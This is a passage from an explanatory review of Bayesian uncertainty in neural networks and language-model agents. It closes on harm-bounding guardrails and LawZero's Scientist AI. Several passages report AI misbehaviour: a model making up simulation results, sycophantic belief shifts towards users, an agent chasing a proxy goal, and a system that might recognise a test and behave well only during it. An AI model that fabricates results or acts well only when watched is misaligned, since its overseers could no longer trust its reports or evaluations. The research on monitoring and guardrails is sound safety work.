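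*Grokking* provides a test case. A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p fits the training examples early, but fails on new ones for a long time before abruptly starting to get them right. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a high learning coefficient to a general one with a lower coefficient. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked when the network started getting new examples right.

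Cullen and colleagues derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution of their network, which has K hidden units and 3pK weights, when K is not too large. This is only K/2 less than half the number of weights, so larger reductions in λ must come from special solutions that use fewer distinct units. They distinguish between which solution has the highest posterior probability and when training reaches it. The number of examples stays fixed during grokking, so the switch at 54,500 examples in the calculation above has no direct counterpart in training time.

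Learning in stages is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) treat training as if it were Bayesian learning and predict that the effect of one example on another can change sign between stages. They trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, then hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. The result is consistent with the Bayesian account but doesn't require it, because the network was *linear* (it had no nonlinear functions between its layers), and the known solution for gradient descent in such networks already shows them learning in stages, starting with the strongest patterns in the data.

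*From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in the estimated learning coefficient coincided with changes in a network's behaviour, so the coefficient looks useful for monitoring training. Some evidence suggests that noisy training drifts towards solutions with smaller coefficients, but nobody has shown that large networks generally reach the solutions to which a Bayesian posterior would assign high probability.

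Even a network that did might not have learned what its designers intended. Levine describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when researchers moved the coin. Both "go right" and "go to the coin" fitted the training data, and either may have the smaller λ.

### How networks represent disagreement

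Someone who uses a network to make decisions needs to know where other networks that fit the data equally well would predict something different. The simplest way to find out is a *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. They trained several networks separately from different random starting weights and averaged the predictions. The spread of the predictions measures how much the networks disagree.

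Suppose two networks each predict whether a machine will fail. In one case both give a probability of 0.5, and in another they give 0.01 and 0.99. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the variance of the outcome divides differently:

| Networks' predictions | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p between networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

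Finding out which network is right would not help in the first case, but in the second it would remove nearly all the uncertainty, so information about the models could be very valuable.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a deep ensemble as an implicit approximation to Bayesian model averaging. The approximation is loose because every member gets the same weight and the training procedure determines which solutions appear. The members also usually share an architecture and a data set, so they can all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is misleading.

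There are other ways to approximate the posterior over a Bayesian neural network's weights besides the Laplace approximation. *Variational inference* finds the closest match to the posterior within a family of simple distributions, often the family with an independent bell curve for each weight. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws samples by simulating a particle moving through the space of weights. Its samples would represent the posterior correctly given unlimited time, but the method is very slow.

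*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. It reports that they consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, on the reliability of their predicted probabilities and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. It cites benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 for this claim, and adds that the advantage narrows once researchers correct the confidence of the individual networks. Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one.

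The Laplace approximation has performed worse. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports that it causes severe underfitting and that its results depend on how the network is parameterized, even when the function is the same. A common fix is to make predictions with a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights.

### Unfamiliar inputs

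Sheinkman and Wade tested Bayesian neural networks on 500 noisy measurements of a wavy curve with one input. They used a single hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units and compared variational inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate, but its error bars were too narrow. Variational inference with max(0, x) units gave more realistic error bars and took much less computation. With S-shaped (sigmoid) units, however, it failed in the widest networks, where its predictions reverted to the prior despite the data.

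They then trained the networks on 370 points from the middle of the range and tested them on the 130 points at the edges. A good method should become less certain there. In networks with 200 ReLU units, neither method showed the expected increase in uncertainty. In wider networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became so overconfident that its intervals contained almost none of the true values.

Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the sampler explored too few of the posterior's many peaks. If so, the problem is the computation, and the exact posterior might do better. Running the sampler for longer is unattractive, because going from one hidden layer to six already multiplied its running time by more than 15 with max(0, x) units and by more than 30 with sigmoid units. Combining several variational approximations, by stacking or as an ensemble, was about as accurate as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and took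 much less computation. These were small networks on an artificial curve, and the test at the edges was deliberately extreme. But since the uncertainty estimates can fail even with one input and a known answer, they need to be tested on unfamiliar inputs to a larger network before anyone relies on them there.

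## Do language-model systems weigh hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a *token*. It can adapt its predictions to examples in the prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For example, after reading "success" ten times, it gives some probability to "failure" as the next word. A Bayesian would compute that probability from a prior and the ten results, but a language model may compute it some other way.

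### What counts as Bayesian behaviour

A Bayesian's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so rearranging them must not change the forecast. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, treating data as exchangeable is equivalent to having a prior over models in which the observations are independent.

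A Bayesian's forecasts also have no predictable drift, which is called the *martingale property*. Before the machine's first run, the owner gives model A a probability of 0.5. A success, which has probability 0.745, would raise this to 0.664, and a failure would lower it to 0.020. The average is

0.745 × 0.664 + 0.255 × 0.020 ≈ 0.5

An owner who expected to end up more confident in A should already be more confident in it.

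A forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 meets all these conditions, although it never learns. To test accuracy as well, researchers need tasks with a known correct posterior.

### Forecasts that drift

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a hypothetical drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model simulates the missing results many times. If the simulated results change its forecast for the next patient on average, the model has changed its forecast without new data.

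They tested this by giving language models 50 simulated coin tosses in the prompt and having them continue the sequence for 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 tosses. With measurements from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a task that described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

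Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate in long sequences. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore give more weight to the short sequences.

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This seems right for exchangeable data, but a language model that writes one token at a time still defines a single coherent distribution over whole sequences. Its predictions could be those of a Bayesian who doubts that the tosses are independent. The owner of a machine whose failures cluster should have such doubts, which are a mistake only when the order is known to be irrelevant. A later paper, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), applies the martingale test directly to the predicted probabilities, which avoids sampling noise.

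### What order dependence costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much order dependence costs in log score. Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and a language model gives 0.5 with the tosses in one order and 0.7 in another. The average of its two forecasts is exactly right, but using one order at random loses 0.021 nats on average. In general,

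average loss with one order = loss of the averaged forecast + gain from averaging over orders

where the last term is never negative.

In one test, Qwen2.5 predicted sequences of 256 symbols, and 1% of a uniform forecast was mixed into its predictions. With two possible symbols, the 7-billion-weight version's forecast of the next symbol lost 0.020 bits relative to the Bayesian forecast, and the 14-billion-weight version's lost 0.011 bits. With four symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, forecasting a 0.6 probability of heads for a fair coin loses 0.029 bits. The predictions were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, especially with little data.

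These losses are small for prediction but could still matter for a decision. The smallest, 0.011 bits (about 0.0076 nats), is four times the loss from using model A's forecast instead of the average, an error that led the owner to run the machine at L = 80 when it should have stayed off.

Order also affects how language models judge evidence described in words. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a legal case over several rounds. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Prompting the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the order effects.

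### Too much weight on new evidence

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by showing them 100 coin tosses, one at a time. The researchers read each model's probability of heads from the tokens for the answer options, so the models could not reason first. Smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In a second task, larger models got better at inferring what type of film viewer a user was, but did not reliably turn this into accurate predictions of the user's ratings.

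*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also reports overreaction, in language models that choose batches of experiments. One of its measures compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. In the machine example, the squared change in p, the probability of model A, averages 0.079 after the first run, and p(1 − p) falls by the same amount on average. An overreacting forecaster's beliefs move more than its uncertainty falls, because some of the changes later reverse. Every language model in the study overreacted on every dataset, with every prompt.

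Sometimes the new evidence is only the user's opinion. *BASIL* (2025), by Atwell and colleagues, studies sycophancy by asking a language model for its probabilities before and after it receives new information, then comparing the second answer with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the first. This method allows for some movement towards the user, which can be rational. For example, if users support true statements 1.5 times as often as false ones, a user's support should raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that *BASIL* found systematic departures from Bayes' rule when the researchers manipulated users' preferences. This test concerns how stated beliefs change, whereas *Epistemic Traps* modelled sycophancy as a response to rewards.

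### Language models that can reason and run code

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first tested whether language models give coherent probabilities for future events. For instance, a film's chance of a review score of 95% or more cannot exceed its chance of a score of 90% or more. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke such rules in more than half of cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could mostly apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers, but they did not hold consistent beliefs across conversations.

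The researchers then invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret a result. Without written reasoning, language models assigned the correct class a final probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic.

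A harder version of the task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but when it could not run one, it sometimes made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

This is strong evidence that language models with reasoning and tools can calculate a posterior. The study probably understates what current systems can do, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open models it tested are weaker than the best systems of late 2026. But the prompts supplied the prior and the likelihoods, so the study did not test whether language models can choose which hypotheses to consider.

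In a game of twenty questions about animals, the language models had to propose their own hypotheses. Reasoning also helped in this game, and Gemma 4 31B's updates were mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions. The researchers calculated the updates Bayes' rule requires from the model's own judgements about each animal, so the game tested consistency, not whether those judgements were right.

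### Good beliefs and good decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate errors in belief from errors in choosing an action. They ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then calculate

total loss = loss from acting on the stated probability + loss from departing from it

The second term, the loss from departing from the stated probability, can be negative. At L = 40, the owner's probability of failure is 0.0167 and running the machine is worth 0.32. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.03 but recommends running the machine. Acting on 0.03 would mean not running it, which loses 0.32. Departing from 0.03 gains that 0.32 back, so the total loss is zero even though the stated probability is wrong.

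With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when the data had at most one feature. With five features, errors in belief accounted for most of the loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning also made decision errors, choosing the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt gave it the probability.

Some of the language models' errors in belief may come from reasonably using a different statistical model that also fitted the data. Sun and colleagues generated outcomes whose probability depended on how many features were present, but the prompt did not say so. When they recalculated the correct answers from the same data, assuming that the probability depended on which features were present, the measured loss fell in every case they tested.

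### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to copy a Bayesian program, an approach they call *Bayesian teaching*. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines the trained models. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program starts with a prior over these preferences, updates it after every choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

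Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the user's true choices. The recommendations show what someone should choose on the available evidence, while the true choices depend on what the user wants, which nobody can know in the first round.

For Gemma 2 9B, Tsvilodub and colleagues found:

| Share of recommendations that match the Bayesian program's | Trained on the program's recommendations | Trained on true choices |
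|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Exact calculation from beliefs decoded from the network | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| After researchers insert a different belief into the network | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The first row favours the Bayesian-trained version because it measures agreement with that version's own teacher, so the other rows are more informative. The researchers decoded the beliefs by fitting simple linear formulas to the network's internal activity. Recommendations calculated exactly from those beliefs were hardly better than the Bayesian-trained version's own, but they were 9 points better than those of the version trained on true choices. That second version therefore encoded useful information that it did not fully use. In the last row, where 0.5 is roughly chance, inserting a belief usually changed the Bayesian-trained version's recommendations as it should, but had little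 such effect on the other version's.

Both versions handled reordered evidence and one random choice by the user, but did worse with three random choices. All these tests used the flight task, and Tsvilodub and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern would appear inside the network on other tasks.

Sun and colleagues studied transfer more broadly. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train Qwen3-8B on artificial data, weather forecasting and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's stated beliefs, but decisions made in a separate conversation improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved decisions but hardly improved stated beliefs. Training on a mixture of the two improved both. The better decisions carried over to new costs and, in the clinical task, to a new option to defer the decision. Training therefore transferred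 more easily to similar decisions than from beliefs to decisions.

### The next word and the answer

A language model's token probabilities can be a poor guide to its uncertainty about a task. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to a jammed part as the cause of a machine's failure, but is equally likely to begin its answer with "The", "A" or "Probably". Its uncertainty about the first word is ln 3, or 1.1 nats, although it has no uncertainty about the cause. Conversely, after writing "the cause is a jammed", a model may give "part" a probability of 0.99, even though four out of ten fresh answers would name the wiring as the cause.

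Papamarkou and colleagues argue that an agent's decisions should depend on its uncertainty about the task. An *agent* here is a system that uses language models and tools to act. They would leave the language models unchanged and keep the Bayesian beliefs in a separate *controller*, which chooses whom to ask, which tool to use and when to stop.

### A controller for testing code

In their main example, an AI system writes a computer function. The unknown outcome Y is 1 if the code would pass all its tests and 0 if it would fail any. The controller starts with a probability for Y and treats each message from a checker as evidence. If checker i sends message z, the update is

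new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × P(z | y, checker i)^α

The exponent α reduces the influence of unreliable checkers, like the learning rate in a tempered posterior. The controller estimates the likelihoods from past tasks with known results, without needing information about how the checkers work.

For illustration, suppose half of all drafts would pass. A checker reports "no problem" for 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. Releasing good code gains 1, releasing bad code loses 4, and discarding a draft is worth 0. The controller should therefore release code only if its probability of passing is above 0.8. With α = 1:

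| Messages received | Probability of passing | Value of releasing the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| One "problem found" | 0.125 | −3.38 |
| One "no problem" | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| "No problem" from two independent checkers | 0.90 | +0.50 |

Suppose two such checkers are available and each costs 0.05 to use. If the first reports no problem, the second has a 75% chance of also reporting no problem, so using it is then worth 0.75 × 0.50 − 0.05 ≈ 0.33. Before either checker is used, the plan to use the second only if the first reports no problem is worth about 0.15.

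Papamarkou and colleagues suggest looking only one step ahead to save computing time. That would fail here, as with the owner's test bench, because no single message can raise the probability above 0.8, so the controller would never use the first checker.

They also apply the idea to a discussion among agents about what caused a computer outage, and to learning which agents suit which kinds of task. They present these examples as starting points and report no experiment comparing a Bayesian controller with other methods.

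### When the checkers make the same mistakes

Two checkers built on the same language model may miss the same bug. In the extreme case, the second message always repeats the first, so the probability that the code is correct stays at 0.75. A controller that treats the messages as independent calculates 0.90 and releases the code. It calculates an expected gain of 0.50, but the release loses 0.25 on average. After ten identical messages, it would calculate a probability of 0.99998.

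Setting α to 1/2 for both messages would give the correct 0.75. If the checkers were independent, though, the same setting would make the controller discard code worth releasing. The right exponent depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes, but Papamarkou and colleagues' rule for setting α uses only each agent's past log score. The rule can also give almost no weight to a useful agent. After 100 tasks, its simplest form would give less than 1% of the total weight to an agent that scored 0.05 nats worse per task than the only other agent, even if the two caught different bugs.

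Recording how the checkers behave together would be better. Suppose past tasks show that both report "no problem" for 85% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4.25, the probability of passing is 0.81, and releasing the code is barely worthwhile. Papamarkou and colleagues also recommend modelling dependence between sources, but they list as an open problem how to do this for agents that share models or retrieval systems.

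### Does an agent need an explicit posterior?

The simplest alternative is to describe the task in a prompt and let a language model decide what to do next. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities limits such systems, and that prompting works well for short or low-stakes tasks. In support of this approach, Filbry and colleagues found that language models that used reasoning and did the whole update themselves performed about as well in their tests as a system that imposed much of the Bayesian structure from outside. Filbry and colleagues still recommend an explicit record of beliefs, because language models are inconsistent between conversations and people need to inspect what the system has concluded. A record of beliefs therefore seems more necessary than a separate program to update them.

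Reinforcement learning can produce good actions without explicit beliefs, as it did in Sun and colleagues' decision training. It suits tasks that recur often enough to provide plenty of feedback. For a new task or a rare failure, an explicit probability and loss make it easier to see why the agent acted and to change the decision if the loss changes.

Robust control protects against the worst plausible case. If nobody knows how the two checkers' errors are related, a cautious controller can count their agreement as a single message and discard the code. Discarding it forgoes a gain of 0.50 if the checkers' errors are independent, but avoids a loss of 0.25 if one checker repeats the other. The choice between robust and Bayesian control depends on whether past tasks give a usable estimate of the dependence.

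### Language models that write the hypotheses

A controller still needs a list of possible outcomes or causes. In *Large Language Bayes*, which Justin Domke introduced in 2025, a language model writes the list. Given a description of the problem, it writes many candidate statistical models as programs. For the machine, it might write model A, model B and a third model with a separate failure probability for runs that follow a failure. Standard software then calculates a posterior within each program, and Bayesian model averaging combines these posteriors with weights proportional to the programs' marginal likelihoods. The language model supplies the prior over models, because the kinds of program it writes more often appear more often in the average. The weighting follows Bayes' rule whether or not the language model would do so unaided.

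The candidates are unlikely to include the true process, so the averaging can put nearly all its weight on one false model. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* keeps the programs but chooses their weights by stacking, to maximise

Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ wₖ exp(bᵢₖ) ] − λ KL(w_BMA ‖ w)

wₖ is the weight of program k, and bᵢₖ is a lower bound on the log probability that program k gives to observation i, given the other observations. The last term penalises differences from the Bayesian averaging weights, w_BMA, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

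In the experiments, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs for each of three tasks, which involved predicting the annual losses of US counties from wildfires, floods and hurricanes. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing:

| Task | Largest weights, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test log score, averaging | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
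| Flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that averaging had chosen, yet the scores were nearly the same. The 20 counties were evidently too few to show which programs should get the weight, and stacking is often unstable in samples this small. The weights also depend on the lower bounds, which can be further below the true value for one program than for another, so a program that predicts well can lose weight because its bound is loose.

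Neither averaging nor stacking can add a hypothesis that the language model failed to write.

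## Can uncertainty over models be used to keep an AI system from causing harm?

A *guardrail* is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that seem too dangerous. Several models of the world may fit the data but disagree about how likely an action is to do harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (posted 2024, published 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping a posterior over these models, which they call theories. The guardrail blocks an action if a plausible but cautious theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

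In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio (2024) proposes checking every action just before an AI agent takes it. He proposes this because nobody can test a system in every situation, and because a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If nine members give an action a 0.001 probability of harm and the tenth, who is right, gives it 0.5, the average is only 0.051. The highest prediction can never be below the correct one, so using it is safe. But one foolish member could use this rule, called maxmin, to block everything, so the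 proposal also takes account of each theory's posterior probability.

### The bound for independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory. The list of theories can be infinite, but it must be countable, each theory must be a different distribution, and the true one must have a positive prior probability. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the theory with the largest product. With probability 1, after some number of observations, the chosen theory's probability of harm is always at least as high as the true probability of harm.

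The proof starts from posterior consistency: with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability and keeps it. Write P* and h* for the true theory's posterior and harm probabilities, and P and h for those of the theory the guardrail uses. Then

P* × h ≥ P × h ≥ P* × h*

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second because the guardrail chose the largest product. Dividing by P* gives h ≥ h*. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

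### The bound for dependent data

Data are rarely independent when an agent's own actions produce them. The second result drops that assumption and applies from the first observation. The designer chooses an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and a cut-off α smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The guardrail then

1. ranks the theories by posterior probability;
2. keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it;
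3. uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true harm probability, at any time or for any action.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. If the true theory generates the data, this quantity never increases on average. For example, suppose model A is true and starts with a probability of 1/2, so the quantity starts at 2. A successful first run lowers it to 1.505 and a failure raises it to 51, for an average of

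0.99 × 1.505 + 0.01 × 51 ≈ 2.00

Ville's inequality implies that a positive quantity that starts at 2 and never rises on average has at most a 2/40, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 40. Model A's posterior probability therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/40, or 0.025. If α is below 0.025, the guardrail keeps A on its list with at least 95% probability. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Its price can have at most a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting for that rise.

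The 5% covers all decisions together, so it does not build up over time, but the risk of actual harm does. If an agent takes 25 actions and each has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 93%.

### The bounds for the machine

Here, harm means a failure on the next run. After ten successes, model A has a probability of 0.909 and gives harm a probability of 0.01, while model B has a probability of 0.091 and gives harm a probability of 0.083. The average probability of harm, weighted by the models' probabilities, is 0.0167.

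The independent-data result does not apply to this pair because model B is a mixture of failure rates. Under B, each success makes the next one more likely, so the runs are not independent. If the owner used the rule anyway, the products would be 0.0091 for A and 0.0076 for B. The owner would then choose A and use A's harm probability of 0.01, which is lower than the average.

The dependent-data result does apply. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.025, so B stays on the list and the bound is 0.083, five times the average. An 80% guarantee allows α as high as 0.095, which is enough to remove B and lower the bound to 0.01. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior probability. It can exceed 1, in which case it is useless.

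| Rule | Harm probability | Largest L at which the owner runs the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 0.0167 | 59 |
| Independent-data rule (assumptions not met) | 0.010 | 99 |
| Dependent-data rule, 80% guarantee, α = 0.095 | 0.010 | 99 |
| Dependent-data rule, 95% guarantee | 0.083 | 11 |
| Same, with B split into ten failure rates | 0.25 | 3 |
| Simpler bound, 95% guarantee | 0.36 | 1.8 |

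If B is true, the bound of 0.083 covers only B's forecast, which averages over failure rates, and the machine's own rate could be higher. To bound that rate, the owner has to treat each rate as a separate theory. Suppose A keeps half the prior probability and ten theories with failure rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% share the other half. A 95% guarantee now requires α below 0.0025. The guardrail keeps the theories with rates of 1%, 5%, 15% and 25%, so the bound is 0.25, although the average is still only 0.017.

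The split version also meets the assumptions of the independent-data result, but that result's rule still selects A and gives 0.01. Ten observations are too few for the result to help. If the true rate were 5%, the expected log odds of the 5% theory against A would reach zero only after about 56 runs. The dependent-data bound becomes less strict with more data, and after a hundred successes it is 0.01 whether or not the owner splits B.

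### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on an artificial problem with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and an action's average reward is the number of its features that count. The agent does not know which features count, so it starts with 1,024 equally probable theories and updates them after each reward. It prefers actions with higher expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

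If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit near the typical average reward of the best action, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Rewards vary around each action's average with a standard deviation of 1, so an action causes an explosion half the time if its average equals the limit, and 10% of the time if its average is 1.28 below the limit. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

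They compared the two rules with a guardrail that used the posterior average and one that used the true theory, which a real system would not know. Each blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold, and the episode ended if it blocked every action.

With low thresholds, the averaging guardrail had no explosions and the cheating one had almost none. With a threshold of 0.1, even the cheating guardrail had many. The results of the dependent-data rule depended strongly on α:

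- With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. The extra risk at first brought more reward, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent often died too early to collect it.
- With intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both safety and reward.

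In the bandit example, the independent-data rule was about as cautious as the dependent-data rule with a low α, even though the rule's assumptions didn't hold. In the machine example, it was less cautious than averaging. This is probably because one theory dominates in the machine example, while the bandit's posterior starts out spread over 1,024 theories, so predicted harm has more influence on which theory has the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm.

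Since each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test where the agent chose actions uniformly at random, the rule with a large α overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate of overestimates came from the less dangerous actions, so a designer should test a guardrail separately on the dangerous ones.

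### Too much caution

These experiments support the objection that a guardrail with a strong guarantee may block too many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020).

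Cohen and Hutter's agent judges each plan by its worst expected reward over a set of plausible models. A more pessimistic agent uses a larger set. At any step, the agent may hand the decision to a mentor, who can be a person or a program known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any unprecedented event in a given class, with a probability as high as the designer likes. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. For example, if a machine has never run at double speed, a model in which double speed destroys the machine fits the data as well as a model in which the machine survives, so the pessimistic agent avoids double speed.

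Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. Pessimism therefore doesn't make the agent useless, provided the mentor already does useful things safely. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealised design that is practical only with very simple classes of models.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) studies language models that can produce any finite text. It shows that if no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a given rule, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The result does not show how often guards make mistakes in practice, and a guardrail that only limits the probability of harm is not meant to be perfect.

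### Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is working on *Scientist AI*, a design that would supply the posterior probabilities needed to calculate the harm bounds.

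*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system whose main part is a neural network called the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Separate software determines how these estimates are used, for example to check another AI system's actions.

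Two features of the training are meant to stop the Predictor from developing goals of its own. First, the training data distinguish facts from claims. A web page asserting that the earth is flat becomes a record that someone asserted it, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should lead it to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Second, the training reward depends only on how close the Predictor's answers are to the Bayesian posterior, not on what happens after someone uses them.

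The guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. By this measure, an increase from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as an increase from 1% to 2%. The comparison also assumes that withholding is safe, which may be false in an emergency. Small increases can also add up. If a hundred outputs each raised the log odds by 0.05 and the effects added, a harm probability of 0.0001 would rise to about 0.015. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment but leave the details to future work.

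This guardrail averages the harm probability over theories, whereas the 2024 proposal used the highest harm probability among plausible theories. For the machine, this guardrail would use 0.0167 instead of 0.083, so any extra caution has to come from the threshold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes using a range of harm probabilities, which lets the guardrail deploy, abstain or defer. It could, for example, defer when the threshold falls inside the range. At L = 40, the owner's threshold is 0.024 and the two models predict 0.01 and 0.083, so the guardrail would defer by asking a person or waiting for more tests.

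The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. It groups possible Predictors by their training loss and proves that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a group. The inequality follows from averaging over the groups, so the argument depends on C and R being small.

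Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not reward finding them. In their example, serious harm would require a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if one misunderstanding made the Predictor misjudge all these messages, and 1% of Predictors shared it, the chance would be 0.01.

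They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also require training to cover questions about safety, so a large shared error would raise the loss and be easier to notice. This does not show that such errors are rare among Predictors with the same loss. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that R is large, but could not by themselves prove that it is small.

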